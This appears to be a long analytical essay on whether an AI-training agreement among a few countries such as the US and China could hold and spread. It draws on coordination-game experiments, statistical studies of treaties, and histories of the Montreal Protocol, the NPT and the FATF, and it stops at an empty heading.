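Group size matters far more in weakest-link problems. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player's payoff rises with the lowest number picked in the group and falls with the player's own number.

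*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) used a version in which each player earns $0.90 if all choose 7. A player who chooses 1 is sure to earn $0.30, but a player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if anyone else chooses 1. Nobody can gain by free riding, because a player who chooses a lower number than everyone else also lowers their own pay, so the only reason to choose a low number is fear that someone else will.

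Weber collected the results of several such experiments. The table shows what had happened by the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one player chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

In the original experiment, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome, while all seven groups of 14 to 16 people ended at the worst. But in this game, much of the decline in coordination occurs between two players and three, so the results don't support treating the two numbers as interchangeable, as people who propose an AI agreement among "two or three" countries tend to do.

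As in Grace's safety-or-suicide race, a player has to be confident of all the others at once. Suppose the others choose independently between 7 and 1. With Weber's payoffs, 7 is the better bet for a player in a pair who is just over 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. In a group of three, the player has to be about 71% sure of each of the others, and in a group of 12, about 94% sure. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the results to the players' uncertainty about one another.

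Governments can talk to each other, which should reduce this uncertainty. But Weber notes that large groups find it difficult to coordinate even when they can communicate, so talking may not be enough.

### Starting with two and adding others

Large organisations manage to coordinate, even though large groups in the laboratory can't. Weber's explanation is that most of these organisations began small. He tested this with groups of 12 students. In five sessions all 12 played from the start, and every group's lowest choice fell to 1. In the other twelve sessions only two students played for the first several rounds, and then the rest joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew in advance.

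In nine of these twelve sessions, newcomers had seen the group's earlier results. When these nine groups first reached 12 members, everyone still chose 7 in three of them. The lowest choices in another three were 5, 4 and 3, and in the remaining three the lowest choice was 1. In the three sessions where newcomers had not seen the earlier results, the lowest choice was 1 by the time the group had eight members. Growing slowly therefore seems to help if newcomers know the group's record, but it is unreliable. The evidence is also thin, because the differences were only marginally significant when Weber compared whole sessions rather than individual students.

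The design resembles an agreement that begins with the United States and China and later admits others. It suggests that the two should first build a public record of keeping their promises, and not hurry to invite others. In a related experiment, Weber had students act as managers who decided when to add members. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the lowest choice in their groups fell. Two started again, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7.

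But Weber's students could do no harm while they waited, because they sat at the side or in another room and collected a fixed payment. A country waiting to join an AI agreement could be training models in the meantime, so the founders would not start undisturbed as the pairs did. Weber's newcomers also had nothing to gain by choosing less than the others, whereas a country that joined a halt to AI training might well gain by breaking it.

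### Choosing which game to play

Negotiators can sometimes design an agreement so that members want to keep it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people would choose such a design. They put 300 students into groups of five. Before each of four five-round phases, the members voted publicly on which of two games to play.

One game was a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each player does best by not contributing, whatever the others do. Each player started with 5 tokens and could give them up to provide every member of the group, including themselves, with 2. In a group of five, each player ended with 10 if everyone contributed, but a player who kept the tokens while the other four contributed ended with 13.

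The other, a *tipping game*, changed one rule so that players who kept their 5 tokens got no benefit from the others' contributions. In this game, everyone wants to contribute once enough others do.

When full cooperation paid 10 in both games, 11 of 20 groups chose the tipping game at once, and the other nine switched at the next vote. Barrett and Dannenberg then made contributing in the tipping game more expensive, so that full cooperation paid 8. All 20 groups in this version began with the prisoners' dilemma, attracted by the possible 10, and half never left it. Contributions in the prisoners' dilemma fell from an initial 62% to 5% by the twentieth round. In both versions, every group that voted for the tipping game reached full cooperation.

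The groups that stayed with the prisoners' dilemma were often those in which cooperation had collapsed more slowly, so partial success kept them from switching to a better arrangement. Some of their members blamed the players rather than the rules, and said they would recommend the same game to a new group and hope its players cooperated more. A student who had tried both games gave better advice, suggesting the prisoners' dilemma with people you know and trust and the tipping game with strangers.

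The vote itself seems to have helped the earlier groups coordinate, because it was public and players learned from it what the rest intended to do. When Barrett and Dannenberg had 20 other groups play both games before voting, five failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of those five voted for it afterwards.

Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping game completely excluded free riders from the benefits of cooperation. An AI agreement could deny outsiders chips and models, but they would still benefit from the safety that a halt brings, so the agreement would probably work less well.

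### Who resents the free riders

Another way to change the game is to add a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only if enough members join. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), 72 students played in groups of six. Each group first voted on how many members its agreement would need. Each student then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined. If too few joined, nobody contributed.

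In half of the sessions every contribution was useful, so the best agreement included all six players. An agreement took effect in 85% of the trials in these sessions. When the group had voted to require all six players to join, the agreement took effect 95% of the time. A single refusal would then have blocked the agreement, and the player who refused would have got nothing from the others.

In the other sessions, only the first three contributions had any value, as would be the case if three countries could solve the problem alone. An agreement took effect in 47.5% of trials. Groups voted for a three-member minimum 59 times, and the agreement failed 31 of those times.

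In one version of the experiment, each player got 10 with no agreement. With a three-member agreement, the members got 13.5 each and the three players who stayed out got 23.5 each. Joining left a player better off than having no agreement, yet many refused even when refusing made the agreement fail. In 18 of the failures, the player responsible had voted for the three-member rule. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality, since these players would rather give up 3.5 than see others earn 10 more than they did. The published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), suggests that concerns about fairness could impede real agreements whose membership rules allow free riding.

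This finding weakens the case for having two or three countries handle AI on behalf of everyone else. The theory in the previous section implied that the United States and China would go ahead with a pact that left each of them better off, no matter how much the rest of the world gained for free. But many students would not accept such a bargain. There were only six groups for each kind of session, and each group played 20 times, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the result.

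### Do others follow a committed first group?

*Luring others into climate action* (Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, 2014) tested the claim that others will follow the leaders, which is the second half of the usual reply to pessimists. The experiment put 434 students into groups of seven. Each player divided 50 units between a profitable project that harmed the whole group and a harmless one that paid less. If the group put more than 105 units into the harmful project, everyone faced a 50% chance of losing all their earnings.

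In most versions, players could first join a coalition whose members had to limit their harmful investment. The limit was strictest for small coalitions. Members of a two-player coalition could invest only 5 units each, whereas an equal split of the safe level among all seven players would have allowed 15 each. The remaining players saw how many had joined and then invested as they liked.

| Version | Average coalition size | Groups that exceeded the limit |
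|---|---|---|
| No coalition possible | – | 89% |
| Coalition only | 1.7 | 83% |
| Small extra returns, for members only | 2.5 | 81% |
| Small extra returns, for everyone | 1.8 | 68% |
| Large extra returns, for members only | 4.3 | 56% |
| Large extra returns, for everyone | 2.5 | 59% |

Leaders achieved little by setting a good example. When they could offer nothing else, the players outside the coalition each put about 29 units into the harmful project, compared with 27 when no coalition was possible.

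Results improved when each new member raised the return on the harmless project, as might happen if countries developed a cleaner technology together. When only members received the benefits, large benefits helped mainly because more players joined. When outsiders shared the benefits, fewer people joined, but outsiders restrained themselves more. Leaders with little to offer therefore did better by sharing it with everyone, while leaders with a lot to offer could do about as well whether they shared it or kept it for members. Even in the best version, more than half of the groups exceeded the limit.

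### From students to governments

The students in Bosetti and colleagues' experiment earned about €13 on average, and those in Weimann's about €15. How often they cooperated is not a good guide to how often governments will cooperate when their security is at risk. Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, because the stakes are small and the players are students in every version. A change that makes coordination harder even for people with identical interests, such as adding a third player to a weakest-link game, is worth considering when diplomats design a treaty.

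Nearly all the players had equal power. McEvoy and his colleagues gave some students slightly higher returns than others (5 tokens rather than 4), which made no significant difference, but the gap between the United States and a country with no AI developers is much larger. A powerful government can also threaten a reluctant one or pay it to join, which the students could not do.

The students also didn't have to answer to anyone for their decisions. Bosetti and her colleagues mention an experiment by İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2014) in which each group appointed a delegate to decide for it. Contributions fell, apparently because the delegates paid most attention to the lowest contribution anyone in their group suggested. If governments behave like this, domestic politics could make even an agreement between two countries harder to reach than one between two individuals.

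Coalition members in McEvoy's and Bosetti's games could not cheat either, because the rules made them keep their promises. These experiments therefore test participation and provide no evidence on compliance.

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, while diplomats can meet for years and learn what the other side fears. They can also try again after a failure, as two of Weber's managers did, but the extra time helps only if they can recover from the failure.

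## Statistical studies of treaties

According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, there are more than 250,000 international treaties. They show what governments did when the stakes were real, which experiments with students playing for €15 can't show. But governments choose which problems to negotiate about and which treaties to join, and because these choices aren't random, they can create misleading patterns in the data.

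Suppose 150 countries with no advanced AI companies ratify a ban on training frontier models, and the five countries with such companies do not. Every member complies. A researcher who compared members with non-members would find that only non-members train frontier models, even though the treaty changed nothing. This is a *selection* problem, because the two groups differed before the treaty existed.

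Selection also affects which treaties researchers can study, because talks that fail leave no treaty to count. If governments negotiate in very large groups mainly when agreement is easy, broad treaties will look easier to reach than they would be on a hard subject. But selection can also make a treaty look useless, because governments may have signed it in response to a worsening problem.

### How long negotiations take

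In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day the governments reached a deal, which was 28 months later on average. Their model estimates how likely unfinished talks are to conclude at any given time, allowing for the members' wealth, their openness to trade and whether they come from different regions of the world.

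Talks among more countries took longer. The estimated rate at which talks conclude falls by about 36% when the number of countries doubles, and by about 23% when it goes from two to three. Diversity among the countries seems to matter at least as much, because talks that crossed regions concluded at half the rate of talks within one region.

Two-country talks concluded at about 2.8 times the rate of larger ones. However, once Moser and Rose accounted for the number of countries, having exactly two made no clear further difference. That estimate is imprecise, but it does not support a sharp drop between two parties and three like the one in Weber's weakest-link experiments.

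The effect of the number of countries is also less certain than Moser and Rose suggest. When they controlled together for whether an existing trade bloc, the European Union or the United States took part, the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth and was no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that a bloc adds many signatories but negotiates as a single party. But their sample contains only agreements that governments eventually signed. If large groups are more likely to give up, the study understates how much harder it is for more countries to reach agreement.

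Moser and Rose were mainly interested in global trade talks, which have taken place in successive rounds since 1947. They write that the rounds became longer as the number of participants grew. The table combines their figures with the average tariff cuts from their column of the same name. The cuts for the first five rounds cover only American tariffs.

| Round | Began | Participants | Length in months | Average tariff cut |
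|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 | 3% |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 | 4% |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 | 3% |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 | 4% |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 | 37% |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 | 33% |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 | 38% |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | over 123, unfinished in 2012 | – |

The pattern is less regular than they imply. Between the Torquay and Dillon rounds, the number of participants fell from 38 to 26 while the length of the talks tripled, although the column gives the Dillon round only 10 months. The long later rounds achieved far more than the four before them. According to the column, the Uruguay Round cut tariffs by 5% for each year of negotiation, while the four small rounds that began between 1949 and 1960 managed between 2.3% and 6%. The strongest evidence for small groups is the first round, in which 23 countries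 agreed on large cuts within months, though the first cuts may have been the easiest.

Other features of an agreement can matter as much as the number of parties. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on many subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. In trade, *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that two-country talks finished faster, but that deeper agreements took significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. An AI pact with an expiry date might therefore take less time to negotiate, though the parties would have to negotiate again when it ran out. A demanding pact might still take a long time to conclude, even between just two rivals.

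### Whether broad treaties ask for less

Critics of a plan to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean said countries had reached consensus on it by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping. If this is typical, real treaties involve the same trade-off between depth and breadth as some of the models.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the trade-off to the assumption that every member must have the same obligations, which Stone and his colleagues also make. In his bargaining model, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems once obligations can differ between members.

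In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded whether each text had certain features and how many countries had ratified it by 2006, then estimated each feature's effect on ratification, allowing for the treaty's subject and age.

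| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Aid available to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Quantified targets were the only demanding feature that seemed to deter countries from joining treaties. Monitoring and enforcement did not seem to discourage them. Treaties that offered aid to developing countries attracted about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without aid. The effect was strongest among the poorest countries, as one would expect if governments joined for the help. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

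This is encouraging, but the study only covers what happens after a treaty has been negotiated, and negotiation is the hardest part. Governments that object to strict monitoring can fight it during the negotiations, so the clauses that remain may be ones that few governments mind. Bernauer and his colleagues admit that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, and that governments may never try to negotiate over the hardest problems. They also can't rule out that most enforcement clauses in environmental treaties mean little in practice. The finding on aid has a similar weakness, because negotiators are most likely to offer aid when they already expect many poor countries to join.

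They argue that treaties do more than record what everyone already wanted. The number of ratifications ranged from 1 to 180, whereas treaties should all attract similar numbers of members if negotiators could satisfy everyone in advance. Their main results also held when they looked separately at rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies.

For AI, a larger problem is that counting ratifications gives a pivotal country the same weight as any other. Offering poorer countries access to computing power might win many signatures and would help with a rule on how people use AI, but it would not give the United States or China a reason to stop training AI models.

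Whether adding countries makes an agreement shallower may also depend on when they join. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that when a large group makes its first trade agreement, its members' varied preferences discourage deeper cooperation. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. This would favour a modest first AI agreement that members deepen later, provided the danger leaves enough time.

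### Why countries sign after others have signed

Treaties often spread from a few countries to many, but a later signature doesn't show that the earlier ones caused it, since the governments may have responded to the same problem. Even when one government follows another, it may be imitating a country it resembles, competing with a rival or giving in to a stronger state. The reason matters for AI because the United States and China could count on reluctant governments to follow them only if they could pressure those governments.

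Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006), in *Competing for Capital*, tried to separate these explanations for bilateral investment treaties. In such a treaty, two countries promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually take disputes to international arbitration. Most early treaties paired a rich country with a poor one. Either Germany or Switzerland was a party to 34 of the first 40. The United States did not take up these treaties until 1981. Governments rarely signed more than 20 a year until the mid-1980s, but they averaged more than 100 a year in the 1990s.

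Many developing countries signed bilateral investment treaties even though they had collectively resisted similar protections for investors at the United Nations. Attempts to write a single global agreement on investment failed, but hundreds of separate deals spread these protections, and by the late 1980s the rich countries were all offering nearly the same text. This gives some support to Grace's idea that similar rules can spread without a central agreement.

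The study covered 1960 to 2000 and estimated how the chance that two countries would sign a treaty changed with what other countries had already done. It found the following:

- **Competition** had the most consistent support. For each extra treaty that a country's competitors had in force on average, its own rate of signing rose by 4% to 11%, depending on whether competitors were defined by their workforce and infrastructure, their export markets or their export products.
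- Imitation had less support. Elkins and his colleagues tested whether countries followed others with the same main religion, language or colonial history.
- Pressure had some support, but the measure was loose. It recorded whether a country had drawn on credit from the International Monetary Fund that year, and a government short of money has its own reasons to want foreign investors.

Some evidence also suggested that governments learned from results. By 1990, each treaty a country had in force seemed to be associated with extra foreign investment worth about 0.05% of the country's economic output.

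Countries that depended on exports of fuel and metals were less likely to sign these treaties, which suggests that the treaties spread through competition rather than pressure. Powerful countries that were forcing treaties on others should have pushed hardest where their companies had mines and oil wells, because a host government can seize those most easily. Elkins and colleagues had predicted that resource exporters would sign less often, since a company can build a factory in many places but can mine copper only where there are deposits, so countries with deposits have less need to compete for investment.

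Competition spread these treaties because countries that signed hoped to attract investment. A ban on training frontier models would instead give countries a reason to stay out, because training could move to them, and the more countries joined, the more an outsider might gain. Denying outsiders advanced chips could change that, but the leading countries would then have to supply the incentive to join.

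Environmental treaties are closer to an AI halt in that outsiders benefit from members' restraint. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) followed 180 countries' decisions on whether to ratify 255 of these treaties. A country's links with the rest of the world generally had a stronger and more positive effect on ratification than domestic factors such as its wealth or democracy. The exception was integration into the world economy, which made countries less likely to ratify. Economic ties alone do not seem to lead a country to follow others into a treaty.

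Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, assembled an even larger set of ratifications. They worked out which countries were eligible to join each treaty, so they would not count Japan, for instance, as having refused a European agreement. They found that countries' decisions depend on one another, and stress the importance of getting key players to ratify early. They also found that eligible countries were two and a half times as likely to ratify a regional agreement as a global one.

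These results suggest that leadership by a few important countries is useful. They don't establish that the leaders forced anyone to follow, since a treaty that suits its most important members may also suit others. A pact between the United States and China would also differ from a regional agreement. Neighbours often share a river or a sea and have dealt with one another for decades, while the United States and China mainly share a lead in AI.

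### Whether treaties change what governments do

Poirier and Hoffman were summarizing a 2022 review they wrote with colleagues, which combined existing measurements of treaties' effects. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

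Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Some of these may still have worked, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many rigorously enough to tell. Still, an AI agreement would probably have more in common with security treaties than trade treaties, so the record is discouraging.

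Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This evidence therefore offers little support for an AI treaty that only requires countries to report on their AI companies, though a treaty also needs a way to detect violations before anyone can punish them.

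This result and Bernauer's finding that enforcement clauses don't deter countries from joining might suggest that negotiators should always include such clauses, but the result could reflect selection. Governments may accept sanctions mostly when they already intend to comply, in which case they would have complied without them.

In the review, treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have smaller effects. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with hundreds of countries seemed to have less impact than those with fewer than about five. He suggested that small groups might be more committed, more like-minded or more accountable to one another. Poirier and Hoffman add that negotiators may gradually weaken a treaty's text to satisfy more governments.

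The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team had planned to compare treaties by their number of members, so they are less likely to have found the pattern only by trying many comparisons. But they call it only "suggestive", and like-minded countries might have behaved well without a treaty. The World Trade Organization, which has over 150 members, is also a notable exception. Treaties from economic organisations like it had measurable effects, while those from United Nations agencies did not.

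The review left out treaties between only two countries, so its results don't show whether a pact between the United States and China would work better than a larger one. Evidence from trade suggests that having just two parties does not guarantee that a treaty will work. *Big treaties small effects* examined 27 bilateral agreements that the United States made under a 1934 trade law. The agreements greatly increased imports of specific products from specific countries, but did not raise total American imports from the countries that signed them.

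Human rights treaties show how hard these effects are to measure, because governments' motives for joining them are especially suspect. In the review, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* found that ratification was more likely to bring improvements in democracies and in countries whose citizens took part in international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification had no effect or was even associated with more violations.

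Long-term trends can also mislead researchers. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that two things can appear related when neither causes the other. If respect for rights and the number of ratifications both rise over several decades, a researcher may credit the treaties with an improvement that had other causes.

A human rights treaty mostly protects people from their own government, so other members lose little when one of them breaks it. Threats to retaliate would be more believable under an AI agreement, because a rival that secretly continued training AI models could gain an advantage over the other members.

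## Case histories: broad agreements that worked

Statistics on hundreds of treaties show that countries often join after others have, but rarely show why a particular government joined. Histories of individual agreements can supply the reasons. The four in this section show what the leading countries had to offer or threaten before the rest of the world followed. Because all four agreements succeeded, they cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

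### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s, scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called the layer a classic public good in a 1997 report.

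A few companies in industrial countries made most of the CFCs, so a small number of governments could do most of the regulating. According to an encyclopedia article, *Montreal Protocol* (2022), the treaty came in 1987, only 14 years after the basic discovery. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required members to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs in stages to half of the 1986 level. Producers could exceed their limit by up to 15% of 1986 output, partly to supply poorer members.

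The treaty's minimum participation clause, which UNEP's *Article 16* reproduces, set 1 January 1989 as the starting date. At least 11 states or regional organisations, accounting for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, had to ratify by then. The clause named no country, but the treaty depended on the largest users. Eleven small countries could not have started it by themselves, and any country or bloc with more than a third of consumption could have blocked it. The treaty took effect on schedule, less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

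Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They were to ban trade in the chemicals themselves, and also to list products containing them and then stop importing those products from non-members. According to Brack, who studied these rules, a non-member could escape the restrictions by providing data showing that it kept to the limits. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to get more countries to join or to stop CFC factories from moving abroad.

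The two aims are connected. Cutting off trade usually hurts the country that does it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that outsiders believed this threat because members feared leakage. If production moved to non-members, members' own cuts would achieve little, so they had good reason to refuse non-members' goods. In the earlier example of countries A and B, leakage could only weaken the pact, but here it also gave members a reason to punish outsiders.

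Threats alone were not enough to bring in poorer countries, which had done little of the damage and expected to buy many more refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India stayed out. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett notes that the payments also made it seem fairer to threaten countries that had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. But the payments created a new problem, because rich countries now had to keep contributing to the fund while cutting their own emissions.

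If Barrett is right that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if it had to act alone, the protocol is poor evidence that a treaty can get rivals to give up something valuable.

He may overstate how easy it looked at the time. In 1987, these governments agreed to cut only 50%, and the treaty would not bind them until countries accounting for two thirds of consumption had ratified it. Governments ready to ban the chemicals on their own would not have needed either precaution. The governments probably became more willing later, as evidence of the damage grew and companies found substitutes, and they tightened the treaty several times.

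Compliance was good but imperfect. The Soviet Union joined in 1988, and after its collapse Russia threatened not to comply. Other members hinted that they would restrict trade with Russia, and Barrett says this worked. In 2019, scientists traced much of an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, to eastern China. They could do so because CFCs, unlike secret AI training runs, can be detected in air samples taken far from where they were emitted.

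Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the treaty now has 198 parties, including the European Union. The OECD report projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 if countries kept to the treaty's timetable.

### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The treaty recognises both countries, along with Britain, France and China, as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate about disarmament.

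Governments began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. It took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992, so the NPT began with only three of the five countries that had nuclear weapons. By 2000, diplomats from 187 countries were attending its review conference, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000).

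Most of these countries gave up very little. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) observes that countries such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours and would probably have settled for less than the treaty offered. Joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors.

Other governments needed a separate deal. Members of NATO, the Western military alliance, already had American protection, and the Soviet Union protected its allies in Eastern Europe. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced material for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction in South Korea, but also promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plan. After the Soviet Union broke up, American mediation and money helped persuade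 Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to join the treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

Verdier argues this mixture was efficient. A single offer generous enough for South Korea would have been wasted on Mexico, while separate negotiations with every country would have taken too much effort. The superpowers therefore offered everyone the same basic treaty and added promises or threats where needed. For a few countries, nothing the superpowers were willing to offer was enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later renounced the treaty.

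He then tested this account on 157 countries, estimating how various characteristics changed the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so. For income, population and aid, the table compares an average country with one a standard deviation above average, which is a fairly large difference.

| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Formal defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
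| Long-running rivalry with another country | −41% |
| Higher income per person | −35% |
| Larger population | −23% |
| More American aid per person | +4% |
| The years 1991 to 2002 | +131% |

The figure for guarantees leaves out the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members were slower to ratify, which Verdier can't really explain. Superpowers also did not give guarantees at random, so an American ally may have joined partly because it shared American aims.

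Verdier also found that countries did not become more likely to ratify as total membership grew. There was weak evidence that a country was more likely to join once its neighbours had, which makes sense if governments mostly feared that a neighbour would get the bomb. These findings give some reason to doubt that an AI agreement between the United States and China would draw in the rest of the world simply by gaining members.

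The leaders also had to keep cooperating. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and other exporters formed a group to control sales of nuclear technology. The exporters soon fell out, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. In that time, Iraq built a secret weapons programme that employed 7,000 people, and countries ratified the NPT at about half the rate Verdier would otherwise have expected. Ratification picked up after the exporters began cooperating again in the early 1990s, but the Cold War ended at about the same time, so their cooperation may explain only part of the increase. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, likewise argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on whether suppliers compete or form a cartel.

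#### Collusion between enemies

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) call the superpowers' cooperation "collusion" because it was partly secret and came at other countries' expense. In their model, the two have to work together because a country under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other. They can coerce a few countries only because most comply willingly. Neither the general bargain nor the threats would have been enough alone.

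According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. They changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became more difficult allies.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews of work on nuclear policy. He thinks the Soviet Union was mainly worried about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that a bomb in India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could lead to a world war. Nuti also points out that by the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other, which gave both a reason to make the Cold War less dangerous.

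On either account, Washington and Moscow cooperated because each expected to benefit, even though they didn't trust each other much. This is encouraging for an agreement between two rivals. But they were agreeing to restrain other countries, and the NPT let them keep their own weapons.

#### How much credit the treaty deserves

More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of these weapons, although earlier studies had found otherwise.

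Alliances and threats did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Despite its promise under the treaty, South Korea tried to buy the French plant until American pressure stopped it. The United States also kept pressing countries after they had built weapons. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, described in the same set of reviews, found that Washington got Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to agree not to test their weapons or announce that they had them.

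The NPT could reassure countries like Sweden because it covered their neighbours too, which an alliance with one country could not do. Sweden had no alliance with either superpower, and in 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly. He did not want to, but said the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government from having to choose. Because most countries joined the treaty, the superpowers also had fewer left to threaten.

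The superpowers relaxed enforcement when they had more urgent concerns. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, because West Germany had already signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, explained that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Nuti's review concludes that non-proliferation was something of a luxury for both superpowers.

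The smaller countries also had some power, and had insisted that the treaty come up for renewal after 25 years. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, the two superpowers together failed to make it permanent during the Cold War, but the United States did so in 1995 by outmanoeuvring a large majority of the world's states. American influence may since have weakened. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American efforts to prevent proliferation are becoming less effective, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that competition among the great powers is eroding the whole system.

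### Financial rules from a small club

In July 1989, the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). The next year it published 40 recommendations for national laws, and later added rules against financing terrorism. The recommendations are not a treaty and are not legally binding. Lawfare describes the FATF as a body of 65 people in Paris with outsized influence on how money moves around the world.

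Fewer than 40 countries are full members, but most others belong to one of nine regional bodies and have committed to the same standards, which they had little part in writing. This is about as close as any real case comes to a few countries setting rules for everyone.

Roughly every ten years, a team of experts reviews each country's laws and visits to see how they work in practice. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, explains the two public lists that back up these reviews. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and are under extra monitoring. The "black list" names high-risk countries, and the FATF asks governments to take protective measures against the worst of these, such as restricting transactions. For many years it asked for such measures only against Iran and North Korea.

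The FATF did not start blacklisting countries until 2000, 11 years after it was founded. Its members had at first rejected the idea and relied on peer reviews and persuasion.

#### Do the lists hurt?

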